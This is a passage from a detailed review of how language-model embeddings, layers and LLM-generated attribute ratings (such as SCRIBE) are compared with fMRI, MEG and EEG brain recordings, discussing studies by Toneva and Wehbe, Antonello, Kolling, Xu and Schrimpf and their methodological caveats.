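A Stanford course handout uses *kitten* to explain the problem. BERT splits the word into two tokens, *kit* and *ten*. The base version of BERT has 12 layers plus the starting vectors (layer 0), so the sentence "The kitten yawned" yields 2 × 13 = 26 vectors for *kitten*, each with 768 numbers.

To reduce the 26 vectors to one, a researcher first averages the vectors for the two pieces or keeps only the last piece's. Keeping the last makes sense in a model that processes text from left to right, because the vector for *kit* can't include anything about *ten*, which comes after it. For the same reason, such a model's vector for *kitten* contains nothing about yawning. The researcher then picks a layer. The vector at layer 0 depends only on the token (and, in BERT, on its position), while vectors at later layers include information from the other words.

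Researchers also have to choose what text to give the model. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares three options in ten language models: the word alone, the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word kitten?", and an average over 50 different sentences. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) also considers averaging several layers. Three kinds of input, 13 layers and two ways of combining a word's pieces already make 78 candidate vectors for *kitten*. Reporting only the best candidate can hide differences between models, as with the 15 transformers tested on Pereira's concepts.

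### Eight readers and a chapter of Harry Potter

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The chapter's 5,176 words appeared one at a time, for half a second each. The scanner recorded an image every two seconds, so each image covered four words. The researchers averaged the vectors of each image's four words, then used ridge regression to predict each voxel's activity from the averages for the four preceding images.

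They tested four models:

| Model | How it uses context | Layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Reads word by word, in both directions | 2 |
| BERT | Transformer that mixes in words from both sides | 12 |
| Transformer-XL | Transformer that carries information over from earlier stretches of text | 19 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Averages word vectors and processes the average | Output only |

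For each word, Toneva and Wehbe gave the model only the most recent words of the chapter, and they varied how many. BERT therefore never received words that the participants had not yet read. Each voxel's score came from a matching test, in which the model was used to identify which of two passages a person was reading during 20 consecutive fMRI images (40 seconds).

Toneva and Wehbe first compared a vector for the latest word alone with a vector for the last ten words, taken from a middle layer if the model had several. Earlier research had found that some language areas respond consistently even to disconnected words, and others only to longer stretches such as sentences. The single-word vectors predicted activity mainly in the first kind of area. The ten-word vectors from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in parts of both kinds. Those from the Universal Sentence Encoder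 did much worse, perhaps because averaging is a crude way to combine words.

Toneva and Wehbe then varied layer and context length together. With more than 15 words of context, the middle layers of all three multi-layer models predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers' predictions improved sharply as the context grew to about ten words, then got worse. Transformer-XL, which was designed for long contexts, was the only model that kept improving as the context grew.

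The regression complicates the comparison because it receives averages for four images, or 16 words, so even static vectors supply some context. A contextual vector can add the order of those words, their relations to one another, or information from earlier in the text. The matching test is also lenient, since two 40-second passages usually differ in topic. The results come from eight people reading one chapter.

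Toneva and Wehbe also changed how BERT uses context. In one layer at a time, they replaced the learned attention, which determines how much each token draws on each of the others, with equal attention to all tokens. This made predictions of brain activity worse in most deep layers but better in layers 1 to 6, for contexts of up to 25 words. The altered models also did significantly better than the original on 8 of 13 tests of grammar, such as choosing between *is* and *are*, though no single altered model did better on all eight. Changing layer 2, for instance, raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.93 on one type of sentence but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.72 on another.

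### Why the middle layers?

Later work has often found the same advantage for middle layers. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) attributes it to the middle layers building up many features of the text, which the last layers turn into a prediction of the next word. The paper's evidence is that, in the more capable models, the layers with high *intrinsic dimensionality* (roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary) predict brain activity best.

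The explanation doesn't hold for every model. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, measured the same quantity in a multilingual version of BERT. It peaked at layer 10, and its rise and fall across layers did not match that of the brain scores. How well each layer predicted the text didn't match the brain scores either.

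Yang and colleagues also looked for a link between layers and brain regions. Some earlier studies had found that early layers best predict hearing areas and later layers best predict areas involved in complex meaning. Yang and colleagues found that most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions, and that the best layer for a given region varied between English, Mandarin and French. Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, report a similar result for 23 people writing computer code in the scanner. The locations that the models predicted best were 66% consistent across layers for the same person, but only 39% similar between people. Researchers therefore can't assume that a particular layer holds concepts.

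### Stories in the scanner

In most recent studies, people listen to stories instead of reading single words. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used public recordings of three people who had listened to 20 hours of podcasts such as *The Moth Radio Hour*. Each person heard about 95 training stories of 10 to 15 minutes, which produced some 33,000 images. They also heard three test stories five or ten times each, so that the researchers could average out noise. The analysis has five steps:

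1. Feed the transcript to a language model and extract a hidden state for every word.
2. Convert the word vectors, which come at irregular intervals, into one vector per image. A method called Lanczos interpolation does this by blending the vectors of words spoken around the same time.
3. Join together copies of these vectors from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier, so that the regression can learn how slowly each voxel responds.
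4. Fit a ridge regression for each voxel on the training stories.
5. Predict the responses to a test story and correlate them with the measured ones.

The test story is not among the training stories, so the regression can't succeed by memorising passages. The design is also closer to everyday language than a list of nouns, but it doesn't isolate single concepts. When a listener hears *kitten*, the scanner is still picking up the response to earlier words, so the score measures how well the vectors predict responses to connected speech.

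### Layer 0 against layer 15

Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, used the same kind of data to compare two layers of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Seven people had heard nine training stories and one test story. The scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling, averaged over voxels with reasonably reliable signals:

| Llama-2-7B vectors | Mean score | Standard error |
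|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, without context | 0.119 | 0.011 |
| Layer 15, with context | 0.239 | 0.022 |

Layer 15 scored twice as high. Squaring the scores gives a rough estimate of the share of explainable variance accounted for, which rises from 1.4% to 5.7%. Context clearly helps, but even layer 15 leaves most of the signal unexplained.

Both sets of vectors come from the same model, so differences in training text or vocabulary can't explain the gap. But the layers differ in more than context. At layer 0, a word that the model has split is still in pieces, and later layers can put the pieces together. They can also add what the model has learned about the word, even when the word appears alone. Layer 0 is a weak stand-in for static embeddings in general, because it was trained as input to other layers. Comparing layer 15 with and without the preceding text would be a better test of context.

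The study by Yang and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of static vectors matters. It used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Layer 12 of multilingual BERT predicted brain activity better than layer 0. When the researchers put both layers into one regression for the English data, layer 12 made a unique contribution in 46 of 416 brain regions, and layer 0 in none. But FastText's static embeddings did at least as well as layer 12, and slightly better on average in all three languages.

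These results are compatible. Context adds information that BERT's starting vectors lack, but good static vectors can compensate for the lack of context in other ways. FastText and BERT also differ in training and vocabulary, so comparing them does little to isolate the effect of context. Yang and colleagues suggest that the book's simple grammar and plot may leave little for context to add. They also gave BERT only the current sentence, which averaged 15 words and included words the listener had not yet heard. The scores are also low, which makes differences harder to detect. No large brain network averaged above 0.038 before correction for noise.

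### What does context add?

Contextual vectors may score higher for reasons other than capturing what a word means in its sentence, although a higher score is often interpreted that way. In "She left her keys at the bank", a contextual vector for *bank* can record that the bank is a building and not the side of a river. It can also record that the word follows a preposition, that the story is about losing things, and that *bank* is the seventh word. All of this information might help to predict brain activity, though only the first piece is about the concept.

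Grammar is part of the explanation. Kolling and colleagues found that some of what layer 15 predicts overlaps with what simple measures such as part of speech predict. Even vectors without context contain such information. Toneva and Wehbe also had MEG recordings of three people reading the same chapter. ELMo's context-free vectors and the number of letters in a word predicted some of the same activity over the visual cortex, starting 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. The vectors' overlap with part of speech came at around 200 milliseconds, in the left front of the head.

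Topic is another part. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) reverses the usual direction by predicting a language model's vectors from half-second stretches of EEG. If the vectors carry context, the decoder can track which passage a person is reading from one stretch at a time, so it may do well without recognising individual words. A story about a kitten keeps the same topic for minutes, which suits the slow fMRI signal even better.

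A word's position in a story can matter because the amount of context given to the model varies. Antonello and colleagues let the context grow to 512 tokens, cut it back to 256 and let it grow again, so a word's vector may partly reflect how much text the model had received by then. A useful control would be to give the model an equally long but unrelated context. If the gain from longer context disappeared, it must have come from the content of the preceding text.

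According to Yang and colleagues, many studies give the model as much context as it allows, while others get better results with 10 to 20 words or with 50. Kolling and colleagues tested different lengths with a related method, in which they asked language models to rate the meaning of each word and predicted brain activity from the ratings. With the largest model, the score was 0.140 without context, 0.180 with the ten preceding tokens and 0.157 with the whole story so far. Ten tokens are often enough to settle which sense of *bank* is meant. The lower score with the whole story may reflect how the model handles long prompts more than how much context the brain uses.

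### Do larger models predict better?

Antonello and colleagues tested OPT models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Brain scores rose by about 15% as the models grew to 30 billion parameters, then levelled off. Adding brain data helped far more. With the smallest model, ten times as many training stories raised the score by 122%.

The researchers suspect that the levelling-off comes from the regression. Larger models have longer vectors, and joining four delayed copies makes them four times as long:

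| OPT model | Numbers per vector | With four delays |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 768 | 3,072 |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 |
| 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 |

For models with 66 billion parameters or more, the regression has more weights per voxel than the 33,000 images available to estimate them. The plateau may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than a limit on what the models contain. Part of the earlier gain could also be due to longer vectors, which give the regression more features to fit. The best layer was about three quarters of the way through the OPT models but relatively early in the LLaMA models.

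Newer models plateau at a much smaller size. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested three families of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on scans of nine people listening to stories. They gave each model up to 20 words of context and used its best layer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters had the same average score, and the model with 1.5 billion scored significantly lower, by 0.07. With only nine people, the study could have missed a small advantage for the largest model.

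Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, for example by deleting weights. Removing half the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model lowered its brain score only from 0.924 to 0.907. Compression often did more harm to the models' handling of grammar and of links between sentences. Brain scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles language.

A score of 0.924 seems to contradict the 0.239 that Kolling and colleagues report for layer 15 on the same kind of stories. The difference is probably due mainly to the noise ceiling. Oota and colleagues divide by how well one person's scans can be predicted from other people's, which is a much lower ceiling and so raises the score. Percentages of the noise ceiling can't be compared across studies that estimate the ceiling differently.

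All these studies need access to a model's hidden states, so they use open models, most of which are small and several years old. BERT dates from 2018, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The developers of the strongest current systems don't provide this access, so the studies couldn't test how well those systems predict brain activity.

### Back to one vector per word

Studies of single concepts often need one vector per word. When a participant sees only the word *kitten* on a screen, there is no sentence to feed to the model. Researchers usually collect many sentences that contain the word, extract its vector from each and average them. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tried this with five language models. Combining many contexts produced significantly better word vectors on standard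 tests, which involve no brain data.

The best layer depends on how many sentences a word's vectors come from. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) used the main direction in which a word's vectors vary, which has a similar effect to averaging them. The lower layers worked best, and vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe and FastText on most tests. But *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) notes that, in the work of Bommasani and colleagues, later layers did better with many sentences. This makes sense if later layers contain more about the surrounding sentence, since it takes many sentences to average that out.

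The choice of sentences matters too. Suppose the vector for *mouse* is (1, 0) in sentences about animals and (0, 1) in sentences about computers. If 80 out of 100 sentences are about computers, the average is (0.2, 0.8), a poor match for a participant looking at a drawing of a rodent. Averaging mixes a word's senses back together in the proportions found in the corpus, as static embeddings do.

Averaged vectors can still improve on older static ones, as Bavaresco and Fernández found when they compared BERT with GloVe on the 320 nouns. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes a more elaborate method, which trains new static embeddings with a contextual model as the teacher.

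### How context changes the arrangement of concepts

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined what a single vector leaves out. They placed each word in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: kitten", and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the concept's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. Subtracting the neutral vector from each of the others shows how the context changed the word's vector.

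Hu and colleagues found that subtracting one fixed vector would not correct for the effect of context, because context does not shift every word in the same way. In the four models they examined most closely, no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in the shifts. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec shifted less, and the direction of the shift varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. An averaged vector may therefore summarise a concrete word such as *carpet* better than an abstract one such as *belief*.

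The researchers also used a measure similar to representational similarity analysis to compare how 23 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, arrange about 300 words. At every layer, the models agreed with one another much more than with word2vec or GloVe. They agreed much less with one another when the researchers scrambled the words of the sentences. The word co-occurrence that static embeddings capture therefore can't fully explain the arrangement the models share.

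That makes it risky to treat results for word2vec or GloVe as results for language models in general. But the agreement among the language models doesn't show that they are a better structural proxy for human concepts. They have similar designs and probably learned from much of the same web text, which could explain why they agree. Hu and colleagues didn't compare any of the models with brain data, so the arrangement the language models share could be closer to the human one than word2vec's is, or further from it.

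## SCRIBE, 2026: asking a language model for ratings instead of reading its hidden states

Hidden states are hard to interpret, and researchers can read them only from open models. Researchers can instead ask a model to rate words as a human would, for example by scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly *bus* is associated with visible movement. Each rating has a known meaning, and any model that answers questions can provide one. Kolling and colleagues built SCRIBE, which uses this method to produce a vector of ratings for every content word in a text.

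SCRIBE's vectors have the same format as the human attribute ratings that did well against text vectors in the studies by Fernandino's group, so they could serve as a content proxy if the ratings are accurate. A language model has to rate the word "bus" using what it learned in training, which is mostly text, without the experience of buses that people can draw on.

### From questions to a vector

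SCRIBE uses the 65 attributes and the 0 to 6 scale of Binder and colleagues. The procedure for a word in a story is:

1. Take the word and the words just before it, ten in all. Words such as *the* and *of* get zeros and need no rating.
2. For each attribute, prompt a language model to rate how strongly the word goes with it in this context. The prompt includes a definition of the attribute.
3. Record the first number in the answer.
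4. Do this with four open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and average their ratings.

This takes at least 4 × 65 = 260 prompts per word, which is feasible for a program but not for human raters. Unlike Binder's ratings, these ratings can change with the sentence the word appears in. *Bus* should get a lower rating for movement in "The bus was parked at the station" than in "The bus sped down the highway".

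### Agreement with human ratings of single words

Kolling and colleagues first left out the context and compared SCRIBE's ratings with Binder's for 535 words. The average correlation was 0.77. Individual models scored between 0.61 (Mistral) and 0.74 (the larger Llama), so averaging helped, as it does with human raters.

The researchers computed this correlation separately for each word, across its 65 attributes, which makes a high score fairly easy to get. A model that gave every word the same profile, with a high rating for vision and a low one for pain, would correlate positively with the human ratings of most words, even though its ratings wouldn't distinguish a lemon from a hammer. The researchers' baseline shuffles words and attributes together, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.77 such a profile would achieve. A better baseline would give every word the average human profile.

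The ratings also depend partly on the wording of the prompt. Small changes of phrasing or scale lowered the correlation by at most 0.015, but it fell to 0.60 when the prompt gave an attribute's name without its definition. That drop is understandable, since human raters got definitions too. More surprisingly, the correlation fell to 0.70 without the opening sentence that calls the model an expert, though that sentence contains no information about any word or attribute.

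Binder's ratings have been public since 2016, so the models may have seen them in training. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used static embeddings instead of large language models partly to avoid this contamination. Kolling and colleagues' second check is less exposed to the problem because it uses new human ratings.

### Ratings that change with the sentence

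For this check, the researchers chose 323 word–attribute pairs. They had one of the Llama models write two sentences for each pair, one to weaken the association and one to strengthen it. For *dinner* and social interaction, the sentences were "I ate dinner alone at home" and "We had dinner together with friends at the restaurant". Then 921 people rated the pairs, with one of the sentences or with none. Each item got about 12 ratings.

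| Sentence | Mean human rating | Mean SCRIBE rating | Correlation | Share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the association | 2.67 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 81% |
| None | 3.23 | 2.18 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Strengthens the association | 4.23 | 3.54 | 0.64 | 75% |

The noise ceiling depends on how well people agree with one another. Without a sentence, the correlation between two individual raters was only 0.40. The correction for averaging, which earlier gave the reliability of two halves of the scans combined, also works for eight raters:

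Reliability = (8 × 0.40) / (1 + 7 × 0.40) = 0.84

The ceiling is the square root of that, 0.92, and SCRIBE's 0.73 is about 80% of it. Binder's ratings reached 84% of the ceiling on the same pairs. SCRIBE's ratings therefore match the new raters' nearly as well as those from Binder's earlier human raters do, although SCRIBE's are up to about one point too low on average.

The percentages are limited evidence about context, because a rater who ignored the sentences would still rate *bus* higher than *treaty* for movement, and so would get a decent correlation in every row. The change in the averages is better evidence, since the mean rises, as it should, from the weakening to the strengthening sentences, by 1.56 points for people and 1.96 for SCRIBE. A stricter test would check whether the pairs that shift most for people also shift most for SCRIBE.

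The sentences are also rather blunt. "The loud thunder made me furious" leaves little doubt that anger should be rated high, and ordinary stories are seldom so clear. Kolling and colleagues name rating natural text as a next step. They describe their data as the first human attribute ratings in context, but *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also reports human ratings of ambiguous English words in context. The claim can hold only for their wider range of attributes, such as emotion and social life.

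### Predicting brain activity from ratings

Kolling and colleagues then used the ratings to predict the brain activity of their seven story listeners. The table sets SCRIBE beside the two Llama-2-7B layers discussed earlier and QAEmb, an older method in which a language model answers 35 yes-or-no questions about each word. The scores are again divided by the noise ceiling:

| Vectors | Numbers per word | Mean score |
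|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 4,096 | 0.119 |
| QAEmb | 35 | 0.178 |
| SCRIBE | 65 | 0.184 |
| SCRIBE, selected attributes | 33 | 0.186 |
| SCRIBE and QAEmb together | 100 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 15 | 4,096 | 0.239 |

With 65 numbers per word, SCRIBE reaches 77% of layer 15's score. Nearly half of those numbers could be removed without loss, which suggests that many attributes overlap. SCRIBE's lead over layer 0 is less impressive because, unlike SCRIBE, layer 0 has no context.

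We can't tell from the table whether asking a model for ratings works better or worse than reading its hidden states, because the ratings come from four newer models, one of them ten times as large as Llama-2-7B. To compare the two methods, the researchers would have to read the hidden states of the same four models.

### Variance partitioning, step by step

SCRIBE might capture part of what the hidden states capture, or something different that predicts brain activity less well. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used variance partitioning to find out. They fitted three regressions for each voxel: one with layer 15 of Llama-2-7B (L), one with SCRIBE (S), and one with both sets of vectors joined together (LS). The parts follow by subtracting the squared correlations with the test data:

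Only hidden states = r²_LS − r²_S

Only SCRIBE = r²_LS − r²_L

Shared = r²_L + r²_S − r²_LS

Averaged over the whole brain, the hidden states explained 0.039 of the variance, SCRIBE 0.028, and both together 0.039. (These are shares of all the variance, noise included, so they are lower than scores corrected for the noise ceiling.) If the two sets of vectors predicted entirely different things, the joint regression would explain 0.039 + 0.028 = 0.067. It explains 0.028 less than that, and this is the shared part:

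| Part | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Only hidden states | 0.039 − 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Only SCRIBE | 0.039 − 0.039 | 0.0007 before rounding |

The shared part is 71% of what the hidden states explain and 98% of what SCRIBE explains. SCRIBE's own contribution is tiny but positive in all seven participants. Adding SCRIBE to the hidden states therefore barely improves prediction, but it is useful for naming some of what they contain.

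The names apply better to groups of attributes than to single ones. When Kolling and Toneva removed one attribute at a time, removing even the most important, *number*, reduced the shared variance by only about 3%. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%, while their separate effects add up to 17%. *Landmark* and *scene*, for instance, correlate at 0.82, so either can largely replace the other.

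### Is the shared part about meaning?

Kolling and Toneva conclude that a substantial part of the match between Llama-2-7B and the brain is associated with interpretable semantic information. Their evidence is shared variance, which is brain activity that either set of vectors can predict. This shows only an association, because both sets could predict that activity through something other than meaning.

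The rate of speech may account for part of the shared 0.028. SCRIBE rates content words, gives all other words zeros, and adds up the ratings of the words spoken during each brain image. When a speaker fits many content words into two seconds, nearly all 65 attributes go up together. The average correlation between attributes was 0.08 across individual words and 0.22 across brain images. The correlation across images fell to 0.07 once Kolling and Toneva corrected for the number of content words, but they did not make this correction for the brain predictions.

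The joint regression is another weak point. With four delayed copies of every entry, it has 4 × (4,096 + 65) = 16,644 weights per voxel, estimated from the roughly 2,700 to 4,000 images that nine stories of 10 to 15 minutes yield. If noise lowers the joint regression's score, the subtraction overstates the shared part and understates SCRIBE's own part. For example, if more data raised the joint score to 0.045 and left the other two scores unchanged, the shared part would fall to 0.022, or 56% of what the hidden states explain, and SCRIBE's own part would rise to 0.006.

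The hidden states could also draw on more context than SCRIBE, 256 to 512 preceding words compared with ten, so the 0.011 that only the hidden states explain may come from longer context as well as from grammar or other kinds of information. Two of SCRIBE's four annotators belong to the same Llama family as the model under study. SCRIBE's agreement with human ratings makes it unlikely that the overlap comes only from this shared family, but Kolling and Toneva don't rule out that it contributes. They studied one layer of one model, with seven listeners and one test story.

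### Where model ratings and human ratings part

SCRIBE's correlation of 0.77 covers all 65 attributes, so it could hide weak ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked at attributes separately. They had four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rate about 4,400 words with the same instructions that human raters had received. For each attribute, they checked whether a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's ratings were. With four models, the seven non-sensorimotor attributes make 28 comparisons:

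| Kind of attribute | Examples | Model not detectably worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Pleasantness, arousal, concreteness | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, touch, hearing | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Actions of the foot, hand or torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six sensory and motor successes. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports median correlations for GPT-4 of 0.77 for the non-sensorimotor attributes and 0.57 for the sensory and motor ones. One explanation the team offers is that people seldom write about the movements involved in using things.

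GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. The more closely people rated an attribute as related to vision, the more these models improved on their text-only predecessors. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from images helped. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) describe language models as a promising way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses. However, the developers disclose little about how the newer models differ from the older ones, and the newer ones probably improved in other ways too.

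A follow-up study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), makes the results harder to interpret. It tested GPT-4o-mini, which also accepts images, yet the model's ratings for vision correlated at −0.08 with human ratings. The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 English words. In a representational similarity analysis of 1,572 test words, its match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's motor ratings also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

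A few thousand ratings can hardly teach a model how the things named by all other words look, sound and feel, so much of that information must already have been in GPT-4o-mini, even though the model didn't use it when prompted for ratings before the training. Wu and colleagues describe a reorganisation of the model's representations, but the training may largely have taught it what the rating scale means. Either way, a poor rating from a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The format of the training mattered a great deal, since ratings recast as questions and answers brought only small gains.

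Researchers can also ask models to list a concept's properties or judge similarity instead of giving ratings. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, and they differed consistently from people in how they tied these concepts to sensory, bodily and emotional experience. In a similarity task, a model might be asked which of *camel*, *horse* and *hammer* is the odd one out. From many such choices, a program can work out an arrangement of the concepts without anyone deciding in advance which attributes matter. This tests for a structural proxy more directly than ratings do. Du and colleagues took this approach in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) cites that study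 alongside Xu's as evidence that training on images makes a model's object concepts more human-like.

### Concrete attributes and sensory attributes

Kolling and Toneva also report a result that seems to contradict Xu's. They repeated the variance partitioning with the ten most concrete and the ten most abstract of SCRIBE's attributes. The concrete ones shared more variance with Llama-2-7B across the whole brain and in three of four language regions. If language models are weakest on sensory and motor features, one might expect the opposite. But the studies measure different things:

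| | Kolling and Toneva | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ratings and hidden states, both from language models, as predictors of brain activity | Ratings from models and ratings from people |
| Words | In spoken stories | In isolation |
| Grouping of attributes | By how concrete the attribute's name is | By whether the question concerns a sense or body part |
| Meaning of a high score | Both sets of vectors predict much of the same activity | The model rates words as people do |

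The grouping alone partly resolves the conflict. Kolling and Toneva took the concreteness of each attribute's name from published ratings. The most concrete name is *human*, but the attribute stands for having intentions, plans or goals, which is hardly sensory. *Complexity* is among the ten most abstract names, although the attribute means being visually complex. Their concrete group does contain *colour*, *taste* and *music*, so the two divisions partly overlap.

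Shared variance is also an amount, not a proportion. Suppose the concrete attributes explain 0.020 of the variance, of which 0.018 is shared with the hidden states, while the abstract ones explain 0.010, of which 0.0095 is shared. The concrete attributes then share more variance in total but a smaller proportion of what they explain, 90% instead of 95%. They could share more simply because they predict more brain activity.

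Most importantly, Kolling and Toneva's comparison contains no human ratings. If language models underrate the smell of coffee, SCRIBE's ratings and Llama's hidden states may both contain that error, and they will overlap just as much. A model's taste ratings can therefore match human ratings poorly while overlapping strongly with another model's hidden states.

Xu and colleagues found no clear overall effect of a word's concreteness on the quality of the models' ratings, and their results suggest that sensory ratings may even be better for concrete words. The models are weak on questions about the senses and the body, both for concrete words like *flower* and for abstract ones like *justice*.

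To connect the two findings, researchers would need human ratings of the words in the stories. They could then check whether the attributes where model and human ratings differ are also the ones that lose predictive power for brain activity.

### Similar predictions from different ratings

Hong and colleagues did have both human and model ratings. They recorded MEG from a storyteller who retold eight stories in Mandarin, and from 22 listeners who later heard audio of the retellings. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions such as space, emotion and animacy. Raters saw each word without its context.

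One regression predicts the storyteller's brain activity from the ratings, and a second uses this predicted activity to predict the listeners' activity. The score is the variance that the ratings explain beyond what the sound of the speech explains. It measures how similarly the storyteller and the listeners respond to the same aspects of meaning.

All six sets of ratings did better than random ratings, and the scores for human and model ratings did not differ significantly. But when the researchers compared how the ten dimensions relate to one another across pairs of brain regions, the model ratings differed from the human pattern, most of all on animacy. Model ratings of emotion overlapped least with the human ratings in what they predicted. Hong and colleagues identify the largest gaps as animacy, emotion and socialness. They suggest that these dimensions depend on dealing with other people,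 which a text-trained model has never done. Newer and larger models came closer to the human results on most dimensions, but not on emotion.

The gap for emotion is surprising, because pleasantness was one of the attributes on which models did best in Xu's study. The way overlap is measured may explain the gap. Overlap is the variance explained by the human ratings alone, divided by the variance explained by the human ratings plus one dimension of a model's ratings. It is therefore low when the model's ratings improve the prediction, so low overlap doesn't show that they are worse than the human ratings.

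The rating scale may also contribute. Raters judged emotion from −6 to +6, and Hong and colleagues converted this to a range from 1 to 7. A neutral word therefore gets a 4 for emotion, while a word unrelated to time gets a 1 for time, and moments without a rated word get a 0. As a result, the emotion scores also mark when a content word occurs, more strongly than the other scores do. The human emotion scores do this too, but the researchers merged them with the other nine human dimensions before the comparison. This could explain why the overlap for emotion was about the same for all five models.

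Animacy is better evidence of a real difference because raters judged it on the same scale as the other eight dimensions. Using ratings from people or from several of the models, it was also among the dimensions that best predicted how well a listener had understood the stories.

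## Schrimpf 2021 and its reanalysis: what a high brain score measures

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, and the best model came close to the noise ceiling on two of them. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system, like the model, is built to predict upcoming words. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles that included Idan Blank later reanalysed the same recordings and found that a few simple features, including sentence length, account for most of what the best model predicts.

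### Calculating and normalising the score

The recordings come from three earlier experiments, including Pereira's fMRI study of people reading 627 sentences in short passages and a study using electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues used only the voxels, electrodes and regions that respond more to sentences than to made-up words.

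| Recordings | People | Text | Noise ceiling | Score of GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading | 10 | 627 sentences in passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| ECoG, reading | 5 | 52 separate sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI, listening | 5 | 8 stories | 0.20 | 32% |

The brain score comes from an encoding model, which they fitted separately for each layer:

1. Fit the model on 80% of the sentences, words or two-second stretches of story, and correlate its predictions for the other 20% with the measured responses. Repeat this five times, with a different 20% each time.
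2. Take the median correlation over each person's voxels, then the median over people.
3. Divide by the noise ceiling, and report the layer with the highest result.

To estimate the ceiling, the researchers predicted one person's responses from other people's and extrapolated to an infinite number of other people. The ceiling for Pereira's sentences is 0.32, so a score of 100% means a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and measured responses. The square of 0.32 is 0.10, so GPT2-XL predicts about a tenth of the variance in these recordings. The ceiling for the stories is 0.20, so a score of 32% means a correlation of 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064.

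The score in Schrimpf 2021 is one correlation divided by another, although the paper describes it as a share of "explainable variance". Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so a score of 50% corresponds to only 25% of the explainable variance. Scores can also exceed the ceiling. Another team reran GPT2-XL on Pereira's sentences and got a correlation of 0.35, which is 109% of the ceiling.

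### Next-word prediction and untrained models

GPT2-XL was also the best of the 43 models at predicting the next word of a text. Across all models, this ability correlated with brain scores at 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language.

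Another possible explanation for the correlation is that learning to predict words leads a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity, whether or not the brain predicts words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* develops an explanation of this kind.

Untrained models, whose weights are random, also scored surprisingly well. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% across the three datasets, while random vectors of the same length, one per word and without a transformer, averaged less than 15%. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the transformer's design contributes to its match with the brain, even before training.

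### How neighbouring sentences leak

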